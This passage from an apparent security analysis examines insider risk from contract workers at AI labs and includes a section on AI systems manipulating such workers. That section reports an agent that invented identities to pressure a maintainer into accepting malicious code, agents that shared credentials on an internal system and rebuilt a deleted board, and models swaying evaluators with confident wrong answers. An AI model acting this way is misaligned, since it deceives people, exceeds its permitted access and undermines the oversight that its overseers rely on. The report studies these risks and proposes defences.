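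They didn't measure the effect of language either. Tóth and colleagues wrote all their emails in English, although many recipients worked in continental Europe. A worker who speaks the client's language poorly may find it harder to question a fluent stranger, or to explain afterwards what seemed wrong.

Even when someone questions suspicious activity, a plausible answer may satisfy them, as the card-game story did at Sumitomo. So it also matters whether people report what they noticed.

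The best figures on reporting come from the phishing tests. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed, 12.5 per cent of recipients clicked and only 5.6 per cent reported the email. Reporting was largely a habit of a few people. Those who had reported one test reported the next 43 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for those who hadn't.

A low reporting rate can still protect an organisation against a mass email. If a thousand people receive it and 5.6 per cent report it, the security team gets about 56 reports and needs only one of them to arrive quickly. But when somebody approaches a single cleaner at night, or rings a single help-desk agent, only that person can report it. At the same rate, the lab would hear of about one such approach in eighteen. The real rate could be much higher, because people may well be more willing to report a bribe than a suspicious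 email, as the cleaners in Washington were.

### Grievance and fair treatment

Security agencies such as Australia's CISC see grievance as a cause of insider acts, but the cases described earlier only partly support this. Smith, the embassy guard in Berlin, was openly hostile to his employer, whereas Goren and the Coinbase agents acted for money.

Case collections such as CPNI's and Herbig's can't show how much grievance matters, because they leave out the surely far larger number of workers who felt just as badly treated and harmed nobody. Offenders who are caught also have a strong reason to cite bad treatment, since it sounds better than greed. A grievance is therefore a poor reason to suspect a particular cleaner, though it may justify looking at how the cleaning firm treats its staff.

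Fair treatment also helps when no one is seeking revenge, because workers who expect a decent hearing are more likely to pass on a warning.

Security tests can cause resentment. Ho and colleagues note that employees who volunteered for interviews tended to view phishing simulations favourably, but that other studies linked the simulations to stress and lower confidence in dealing with threats. The volunteers may have been the people who minded least. A lab that tricks its agency staff and then has the agency punish those who fail would give them a grievance and a reason not to report their next mistake.

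## Could an AI system make use of these workers?

People planned every theft and deception described so far, but an AI system could be involved in two ways. A thief, a rival company or an intelligence service could use AI as a tool, for instance to write to hundreds of support workers at once. An AI system could also enlist a worker without any such person or group directing it, either to pursue an aim its developers never intended or to finish a task they gave it.

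An AI system could use a technician or a cleaner to act on physical objects for it. Martin and Mercer count "physicality" among the main differences between AI systems and human insiders, because most AI systems can affect physical objects only through an intermediary, such as an infrastructure control system.

In both cases, whoever or whatever makes the request needs a way to contact the worker and must know enough about the site to ask for the right thing. The worker also needs a reason to comply, such as money or a threat. Unless the worker is a willing accomplice, the task must also look innocent.

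| Condition | A person using AI | An AI system with no such person behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A channel to the worker | Phone, email and social media, as before | Only the accounts and tools that people have connected it to |
| Knowledge of the site | Public information, and whatever an insider passes on | Possibly far more, if it already works inside the lab |
| Something to offer or threaten | The person's own money or threats | Money only if somebody gave it a budget; threats if it can read private messages |
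| A task whose purpose is hidden | An invented story | An invented story, or an order that looks routine |

A lab doesn't have to defeat all four. If an AI system that writes code has no way to contact the guards, it hardly matters how persuasive the system is.

### Reaching the worker and knowing the site

A person using AI can already reach these workers by ordinary means. Criminals found Coinbase's support agents and telephoned Twitter's employees without needing AI. AI reduces the effort each attempt takes. The choice of email made a large difference in the San Diego phishing trial, so someone who can quickly write many versions has a better chance of finding one that works. This advantage doesn't apply to a cleaner who has no work email.

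Knowledge may be the easiest condition for an AI system inside a lab to meet. The engineer in the OpenAI bugging case allegedly asked an internal AI assistant about meeting rooms, which suggests that the assistant could access that kind of information. A system that can also read calendars and staff lists would have more information about the building than most outside recruiters.

Whether and how an AI system can contact these workers depends on what the lab has connected it to. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools) may be able to send email or open a repair request, or it may be confined to a folder of code. The lab can decide this separately for each agent.

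### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes.

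AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for three weeks.

Much of the AI's advantage came from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. This matters for support workers because a guard reading messages on a phone between rounds won't absorb 300 words at a time. But the slowed-down AI still did as well as a coached champion, and a recruiter can run as many copies as the budget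 allows.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. This is mildly reassuring about recruitment, because an informant has to stay committed for months, but not about help-desk agents, who need to be convinced only long enough to reset a password.

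Slow, hidden persuasion looks even weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

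A chatbot that waits for a subject to arise may get few chances to argue about it, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a lab's AI assistant could gradually win over the staff who use it without their noticing.

### From opinions to breaking a rule

Nobody in either study had to break a rule. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with a policy, and the donors gave away part of a pound they had just received. A guard who lets a stranger into a server hall could lose their job and perhaps face prosecution.

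Success at changing people's opinions also doesn't reliably predict success at changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which the two effects were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations, the kind that shift opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act.

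Outside experiments, a persuader also has to get people to listen. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experiments make persuasion easier because the participants have volunteered to listen. He cites an American election campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

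This is a good argument about elections but a weaker one about bribery. At those rates, a campaign that contacted 1,000 people would get 17 replies and two or three long conversations. So few conversations would not help a candidate, but a recruiter may need only one support agent. Some workers also can't ignore strangers. Help-desk agents, for example, are paid to answer the phone and solve the caller's problem.

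An AI system's ability to deceive workers may matter more than its ability to persuade them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. An attacker would use whichever worked, but a deceived worker doesn't need to be persuaded to break a rule, because they think they are following one. Dutch university staff handing keys to a stranger is a closer comparison for that kind of attack than people's views on economic policy.

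In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

It remains unclear how good AI is overall at getting people to do things. Linch (2026) considers this ability much less well understood than AI's skill at mathematics or cybersecurity. That analysis, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, was written for the research group Forethought and counts deception as part of persuasion.

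### AI agents that already hire people

AI agents have begun to employ people openly. The start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that at a café the company also runs with AI agents, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers.

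Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. It did not tell them up front in their interviews that an AI agent would be their only boss, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site. Nothing in these accounts suggests a plan to deceive them, but the omission shows that a person can get through a job interview without being told who or what they will work for.

People supplied much of what Luna lacked. Andon Labs provided the money, helped with the lease and permits, and legally employs the workers, whose pay is guaranteed. Luna recommended dismissing one worker after months of warnings and extra training, and only after somebody reminded it of its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

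The shop shows that an agent can find and direct workers when a company gives it a budget and a legal identity, but not that an agent could do so in secret.

RentAHuman, an online marketplace, comes closer to what an agent with no company behind it would need. Agents can use the site to hire people for physical errands, and RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* suggests inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package or documenting an event. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent could commit physical crimes through people hired this way, since it gains their abilities. The paper's argument is about what is possible, and its examples from the site are mundane, such as reviewing a restaurant or tasting a food product.

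*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found little work on offer. On 20 February 2026 the site had 303 live listings and claimed 539,000 registered workers, or nearly 1,800 workers for each listing. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The site's records show whether a listing came through an agent's connection or the ordinary web page, but not who wanted the job done, because a person may be directing the agent.

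Somebody hired through such a site has no badge, so a lab's reception desk should stop them like any other stranger. The worrying hire would be someone who already works in the building and takes odd jobs on the side. Labs could ask their contractors to tell staff to report any offer of money for something at the workplace, even if it seems trivial or the buyer appears to be software.

### When the order looks routine

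Hiding the purpose of a task is an old trick. The woman who wanted the trade group's rubbish in Washington told the cleaners' firm that she was investigating a criminal case. Support workers are easier to mislead than most employees because they often carry out instructions without being told why. An electrician who gets a request to switch off a unit on the third floor doesn't usually ask what it's for.

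If workers already take instructions from software, an AI system could direct them without a cover story. At the San Francisco shop, Luna scheduled no one for the opening day, then contacted its new employees, one of whom came in at the last minute. The request was genuine and the worker was right to comply. But where software makes mistakes and sends urgent corrections, a false message would look much like a real one.

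The same would be true of a lab or a building contractor that let agents handle repair tickets, visitor lists and shifts. An intruder who got into the ticket system, or an agent that misused it, could send a worker a false order without having to persuade them. The worker's best protection would be a person they could ring who knew the site and could tell whether the order made sense.

### A deception that nobody requested

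In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive and pressure a real person without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking challenge, running it 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

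All four conditions were present in some form. The agent had a channel because AISI had deliberately given it internet access. It had researched its target, it applied pressure, and it tried to pass off harmful code as an ordinary contribution. It failed because someone checked the code before approving it.

The circumstances were unusual, though. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the test. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world. Unlike a caterer, the software maintainer routinely reviewed code and was used to rejecting it.

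Experts disagree about what the incident means. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that AI systems hack when asked to. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems. He said the labs couldn't prevent such behaviour despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

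Mitchell is right that the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and "going rogue" is a misleading description of that. If anything, this makes the case more relevant to a lab's support staff, because an AI system doesn't need a secret ambition to try to manipulate someone. A hard task, a way to communicate and a person blocking its progress may be enough.

### Treating AI as an insider

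Some specialists would now apply insider-risk programmes to the AI systems themselves. Martin and Mercer observe that their definition of an insider, a person who betrays trust, still works if "entity" replaces "person". They compare AI systems with human insiders on factors such as access, competence, covertness and whether an outside party is directing them.

They also look for equivalents of the usual personnel-security measures for AI models. Testing a model before use takes the place of pre-employment checks, and the document that a developer publishes about a model serves as a kind of CV. Inspecting its training data is the nearest thing to asking about an applicant's associates. Access limits, monitoring and reporting channels carry over with little change, and decommissioning takes the place of dismissal.

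*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, makes a similar case to the US government. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or personnel, so programmes built on them may overlook an AI model that can read classified files. The memorandum recommends testing models under hostile conditions in the setting where they will be used, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to prevent harm if a model gets past both.

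Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity between the risk from AI models and the risk posed by people when they call the two "functionally indistinguishable." An employer can run a model through thousands of trial situations before using it, but can't do this with a job applicant. Nobody can recruit a model by threatening its family. A model also has no badge to get into restricted areas, so it might seek help from a worker who has one.

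Martin and Mercer warn that people tend to accumulate permissions as they move between jobs, and that an AI system might gain more permissions by persuading a systems manager that it needs them to do its work. The same caution could apply to the people an agent can contact. If an agent has no reason to write to the guards or the cleaning firm, the lab can block it from doing so. The lab can also record what its other agents say to staff.

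Evidence that models would misuse such access comes largely from tests. Pistillo and colleagues list blackmail and sabotage among the behaviours researchers have observed, but acknowledge that a model which misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so in real use. Tests can also have effects outside the test itself, as Scientific American reports happened at OpenAI. It reports that agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used one of OpenAI's internal systems over several weeks to share login credentials and assign one another work. After OpenAI deleted their message board, they built another. No support workers were involved, but the agents used the lab's own systems in a way nobody there had intended.

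### Why an AI system might prefer an engineer

None of these cases involved an AI system recruiting a lab's cleaner, guard or technician. Martin and Mercer point out that few cases of AI insiders had come to light because hardly anyone was looking for them. Their point is fair and gives a reason to look, but it isn't evidence that such a case exists.

An AI system that needed more access would usually get further by asking an engineer than by finding a way to contact a cleaner, who can't grant it. Engineers already talk to models all day, give them permissions and run the code they write. The agents in the AISI and OpenAI incidents worked through software and the people who manage it, and had no obvious need for anyone to carry out physical tasks.

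The objection is weaker for a data-centre technician, who can unplug a machine or replace a drive, and for a help-desk agent, who can restore a locked account. It is weakest for outsourced evaluators. They have little access to the lab's systems, but their job is to read what a model writes, so the model needs no other channel to them. It would only have to make a bad answer look good, without bribing them or sending them anywhere.

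Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit it. Their results suggest how this might happen without anyone intending it. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so an evaluator in a hurry may give high marks to an answer that is long, confident and wrong. If the lab uses those marks in training, it will reward the model for such answers. A lab can measure the problem by mixing in answers it knows to be false and counting how many the evaluators approve.

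## Which access controls limit the harm, and which do AI labs use?

Mixing in known false answers catches an evaluator's mistakes only after they happen. Most access controls work earlier, by limiting which rooms, systems and objects a worker can reach. Their main advantage over training is that they don't depend on what the worker wants or believes. If a caterer's badge doesn't open the server hall, it won't work there for a caterer who wants money, a caterer under threat, or a stranger who has borrowed the badge.

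Access controls still depend on the people who run them. At Sumitomo, the man in charge of the doors and cameras was the insider. If a lab lets one contractor reprogram its locks, better locks add little protection, because a recruiter can approach that contractor instead.

### Zones, permissions and expiry dates

A zone is a part of a building with its own locked boundary. A lab might put its canteen in one zone, its research floors in another and its servers in a third, and let each badge open only the zones its holder works in. Caterers then have no reason to be near a researcher's desk, so anyone who sees one there knows something is wrong. A caterer there would not stand out if every badge opened every zone.

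Least privilege should apply to logins as well as to physical zones. In 2013 thieves got into the systems of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning contractor and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. RAND lists the case among its examples of attacks through suppliers. It was reasonable for the contractor to have a login for matters such as billing, but an intruder should not have been able to get from there to the tills.

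Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate least privilege with a hypothetical lab that has found a cheaper way to train its models. A researcher on another team needs to know how the method depends on the training data. With no limits on sharing, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Under a need-to-know rule, the team leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. An impostor who later persuades the help desk to reset her account would then find only the summary.

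Labs also need to remove permissions when workers leave or no longer need them. Turnover among contract workers is high, and the lab may not hear promptly that one has left. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. PS-7, the control on external personnel, requires an agency to make its outside providers report, within a set time, the transfer or dismissal of anyone who holds the agency's "credentials and/or badges" or has privileges on its systems. PE-2, a control on physical access, requires the agency to keep a list of who may enter, review it regularly and remove people who no longer need access.

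The notification rule still relies on the cleaning firm to send a message. If badges expire every month unless somebody renews them, forgetting locks out a current worker instead of keeping a former worker's access active. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar approach in its 2009 security rules for power reactors. At least every 31 days, a manager who directed a person's work had to reapprove that person's place on the list for unescorted access to "vital areas", which contain the equipment that prevents a release of radiation.

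A lab could usefully copy the rule that the manager who directs the work signs the access form. That manager knows whether an electrician still needs to enter the plant room, whereas a security office in another city can only check that somebody has filled in the form.

### Escorts, pairs and daylight

Escorted access, which lets visitors enter only with a cleared member of staff, suits people who come rarely, such as a cooling engineer on an emergency call. It is a good defence against impostors if the escort understands the job. NIST's control on maintenance personnel, MA-5, allows a repairer without clearance to work under supervision, but the supervisor must have the "required access authorizations and technical competence". An office assistant escorting the engineer would notice if they photographed the servers, but probably not if they fitted an extra part.

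An enhancement to the same control covers people who work near a computer system without touching it. NIST's examples are "physical plant personnel and custodial personnel". They must have the access authorisation that the area requires unless someone escorts them. But NIST leaves this enhancement out of all its standard baselines, including the one for the most sensitive systems, so an agency has to choose to add it.

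The 2009 reactor rules were stricter. One escort could take at most ten visitors around the fenced area and five around a vital area, and only if the escort could still watch all of them. Escorts needed their own clearance for the area and a way to call security. They also had to know what each visitor was allowed to do there, so that they could notice if a visitor did anything else.

Escorting works less well for people who come every day. It takes up an employee's time, and an escort who has followed the same cleaner around for six months has probably stopped paying close attention. For regular workers, it makes more sense to limit which areas they can enter and keep escorts for the few most sensitive rooms.

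Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. If one worker in a hundred would help a thief and pairs formed at random, both members would be willing in only one pair in ten thousand. The real figure is higher, because friends like to work together and a recruited worker may be able to choose their partner. The rule also helps against deception, because a caller who has persuaded one worker hasn't yet persuaded the second. It is well suited to switching off a camera, admitting a weekend visitor, taking a drive out of the server hall and resetting an account with wide powers.

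If cleaners work during office hours, other staff can see them without being assigned to watch. Researchers also get to know the cleaners, so a stranger in the same uniform is easier to spot. Daytime cleaning makes it harder to open a drawer or plant a device, but it exposes live screens and conversations as well as the papers and whiteboards a night cleaner would see. Late afternoon may be a good compromise, when the floor is quieter but not empty.

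### Less to find, and less to plug in

Clearing desks and whiteboards removes what a worker could read or photograph. This especially helps protect algorithmic insights. Staff who photograph a whiteboard before wiping it keep the notes but create another copy to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that staff lock these photographs away with notebooks and printouts.

Controlled waste means paper goes into a locked bin and then a shredder, and somebody wipes or destroys old drives before they leave the building. The shredding firm is also a contractor, and the case of Randy Jeffries, the Washington messenger, shows why a member of the lab's staff should watch the shredding.

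At high-security sites, guards may also inspect bags at the exit. In 2024 a court sent a shipyard contractor to prison for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment from the US Navy. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the equipment included hard drives and computers associated with sensitive systems. Bag searches might have caught some of it, but they would not stop someone from leaving with an idea they had memorised.

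Blocking a computer's ports stops it from accepting unapproved devices. This protects against a bribed technician with a drive and a well-meaning cleaner who plugs in a drive they found. It doesn't help against a recorder or camera that needs only electricity.

A lab has to search for planted devices. If somebody plants a recorder at a random time between monthly sweeps, it will run for about two weeks on average before the next one, and perhaps longer if the searchers miss it. OpenAI apparently found the recorder in its conference room within days. Irregular sweeps are better than sweeps on a fixed date, because a regular worker can learn the date.

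### Confirming the order

The other controls help little when a worker with proper access follows a false instruction. The remedy is to confirm the instruction through a second channel, such as calling an employee back before a password reset. The same check works for repairs. If an engineer arrives with a work order for the cooling system, the guard calls the maintenance firm on the number in the contract, not the number on the order, so an impostor would need to control the firm's phone line as well as produce a convincing work order.

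This fails if both channels run through the same system. Anyone or anything that can create a false repair ticket may also be able to change the contact number beside it, so the list of numbers should be kept in a separate system.

Management also needs to support the check, because it will sometimes delay a real engineer while the servers overheat. A guard who expects a reprimand for the delay will stop making the call. An on-call manager with the authority to decide at night would take that pressure off the guard.

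The ratings in the next table are rough judgements based on the earlier cases, not measurements.

| Control | Worker acting alone | Recruited worker | Deceived worker or impostor | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones and least privilege | Strong | Strong | Strong | Somebody grants an exception and never removes it |
| Expiring badges | Some | Some | Some | Managers renew every badge without looking |
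| Escorted access | Strong | Some | Strong | The escort is bored or doesn't understand the work |
| Two-person rule | Strong | Strong | Some | The same two friends always work together |
| Daytime cleaning | Some | Some | Some | Screens and conversations are exposed |
| Cleared desks, boards and waste | Strong | Some | Some | A few people forget each day |
| Blocked ports | Some | Some | Strong | The device needs only power |
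| Device sweeps | Some | Some | Some | The device does its work between sweeps |
| Confirming orders | Little | Little | Strong | The number comes from the false order itself |

### Night cleaning of a research floor

Suppose 100 researchers share a floor, and ten of them work on the lab's most sensitive project. Two contract cleaners work there three hours a night, 250 nights a year, when nobody from the lab is present. They clean separately but share a badge that opens every door. The researchers leave papers on desks and equations on whiteboards. Either cleaner could photograph the sensitive project's whiteboard on any of those nights, and the door log would not show which of them had gone in.

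The lab moves the ten researchers into a room with its own lock, for a one-off cost of $10,000, and makes the changes below. The prices are assumptions, with researchers' time at $150 an hour, security officers' and administrators' time at $60 an hour, and outside services at round sums.

| Change | Assumed cost a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Personal badges that work only during the shift and exclude the locked room | $6,000 | Somebody borrows a badge |
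| Half an hour of escorted cleaning in the locked room each afternoon | $7,500 | The escort is careless, or is the insider |
| Two minutes a day for every researcher to clear desk and whiteboard | $125,000 | People forget |
| Locked waste bins and supervised shredding | $5,000 | Paper goes into the wrong bin |
| Blocked ports on all computers | $6,000 | Devices that need only power |
| Monthly sweep of the locked room and meeting rooms | $36,000 | A device runs for two weeks or so |

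The yearly total is $185,500, or $1,855 per researcher. Two thirds of that is the value of the time researchers spend clearing their desks, which doesn't appear on any invoice. If only the ten people in the locked room had to clear their desks, that item would fall to $12,500 and the total to $73,000. Escorting both cleaners around the whole floor every night would cost $90,000, or $45,000 if they worked together under one escort.

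Clearing desks also fails whenever a researcher forgets. If each researcher forgets one day in 20, about five of the 100 desks will have something left on them on a typical night, and a cleaner secretly working for someone else would soon find one. In the locked room, all ten desks would be clear on about 60 per cent of days, and an escort would be with the cleaner on the others. The separate room protects the sensitive project most, and clearing desks adds a second layer of protection.

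The cleaners still work alone at night among 90 desks. A cleaner could plant a recorder in an ordinary meeting room, where researchers from the sensitive project might talk too freely. The lab has also done little about the guards. They can probably open the locked room, and one of them may be the escort, so somebody outside the guard team should read the door log.

The changes also affect honest cleaners, who could lose pay if the lab cuts half an hour from the night shift without adjusting the contract. It would be sensible to pay for the afternoon visit as extra hours.

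### RAND's levels 3 to 5

Those changes would bring the floor close to some of what RAND expects at security level 3. The table lists only the measures for premises and people from RAND's 2024 benchmarks and 2026 additions.

| Level | Premises | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the servers; sweeps for intruders about hourly and for devices about monthly; clear desks; blocked ports; nothing sensitive visible through windows | Background checks on employees; random spot checks; suppliers with access to sensitive material as secure as the lab |
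| 4 | More guards; a log of all access; biometric entry to the most sensitive zones; no personal devices there; searches on the way out; soundproof rooms; tamper sensors on server racks | Two people needed to reach the most sensitive insights; occasional integrity tests; rotation of duties and compulsory holidays for powerful roles |
| 5 | US government standards for rooms that hold its most secret intelligence; supervised access for everyone; rigorous inspection of devices | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work on sensitive insights; possibly living quarters on site |

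RAND offers both sets as rough guides, not compliance checklists. They contain little specific to support workers. The most relevant item is the level 3 rule on suppliers, which requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to match the lab's own security. A cleaning company would find that almost impossible. The practical solution is to keep sensitive material where its cleaners can't reach it, so that the rule doesn't apply.

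Other measures affect support workers indirectly. RAND wants labs at level 3 to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard for firms that handle sensitive government information. The standard requires firms to escort visitors and supervise maintenance workers who lack authorisation. RAND also wants the lab itself or a high-end security firm to protect the data centre, rather than the building's owner, whose guards would not answer to the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect labs, as early as level 2, to promptly cancel a departing contractor's badge and logins and recover any equipment.

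At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Few support workers should need a place on any of these lists. But if a data-centre technician can pull out a drive that holds the weights, the lists omit someone who has access, and the lab has to rely on encryption to protect the weights.

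RAND also wants employees to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something before the arrest. A lab can't expect employees to notice such behaviour in cleaners who arrive after they have gone home. The 2009 reactor rules went further by making everyone with unescorted access, including contractors, responsible for reporting questionable behaviour by others.

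The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top levels. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial.

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that companies can build level 5 data centres with proven technology, as long as the centres only run finished models. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. They would need very few support workers, and each one would matter a great deal to security. These centres would not protect the offices where researchers develop new models.

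### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

To guard against insiders, the code recommends background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. It also recommends letting only people who need to be there into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspecting those places regularly for unauthorised people and devices. A company can use different measures if they achieve the same goals.

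California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers contractors whether the company counts them as internal or external. But the law lets each company choose its own measures and redact details from the published version to protect its security.

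The code's insider measures and this part of SB 53 focus on protecting model weights. They do little to protect algorithmic insights, which office cleaners and caterers are much more likely to come across than weights. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contract guard who reported that someone kept propping open the server-room door would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

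The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Hiscott and Hendrycks note that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also includes oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

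The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to point out one another's failures, but they can't inspect one another's buildings. An independent auditor could, and "robust internal controls" might well include the terms of a cleaning contract, depending on what the auditor decides to examine.

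### What the labs disclose

The labs' own frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, but also cover security. Companies revise them often, and the versions described here date from 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale of security levels. In February 2025 it recommended level 2 for most of its capability thresholds, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 isn't meant to stop insiders, so the framework recommended defences designed with insiders in mind only for the thresholds at levels 3 and 4.

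Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it was using more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. That limit makes it hard for anyone, whatever their job, to copy a huge file out quickly. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time did not require this level of security to stop "sophisticated insiders", roughly meaning people with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. That exclusion might cover some technicians but would not cover an office cleaner.

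OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, relies on restricted access and several layers of defence for its more capable models. None of the three documents has a section on contractors or sets rules for cleaners, guards or caterers. The labs may set strict rules in their contracts with outside firms, but the public can't tell.

CNBC reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had begun to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices. The Financial Times reported that July that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms and restricted which staff could know about certain projects. RAND reserves both measures for level 3 or above. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room turned up more than a year after the Financial Times report, which shows that a lab can be well ahead in one respect and behind in another.

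That discovery did not surprise several former employees, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, some of them before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

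OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain the model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. A Reuters source said that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure.

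The two accounts are compatible, because the critics describe a store that was open to too many people, while OpenAI says the most valuable material was elsewhere. The sources are anonymous, and former employees may know more about past practice than current practice. But OpenAI reassigned a quarter of a department to the problem, which suggests that it didn't consider the problem solved.

The complaints are about engineers' access, but that access also affects how much damage a support worker can do. If a lab keeps its code in one large store, an attacker calling the help desk can benefit from impersonating any engineer with access to it. Splitting the code into separate stores means the attacker has to know which engineer to impersonate, and it lets the help desk apply its strictest checks to a short list of names.

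*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from US intelligence to help them resist espionage by foreign states, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). These recruits come from agencies that normally escort repairers who lack security clearance. They may find escorts easier to introduce than a rule that researchers wipe their whiteboards every evening.

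## What does vetting catch, and whom does it wrongly shut out?

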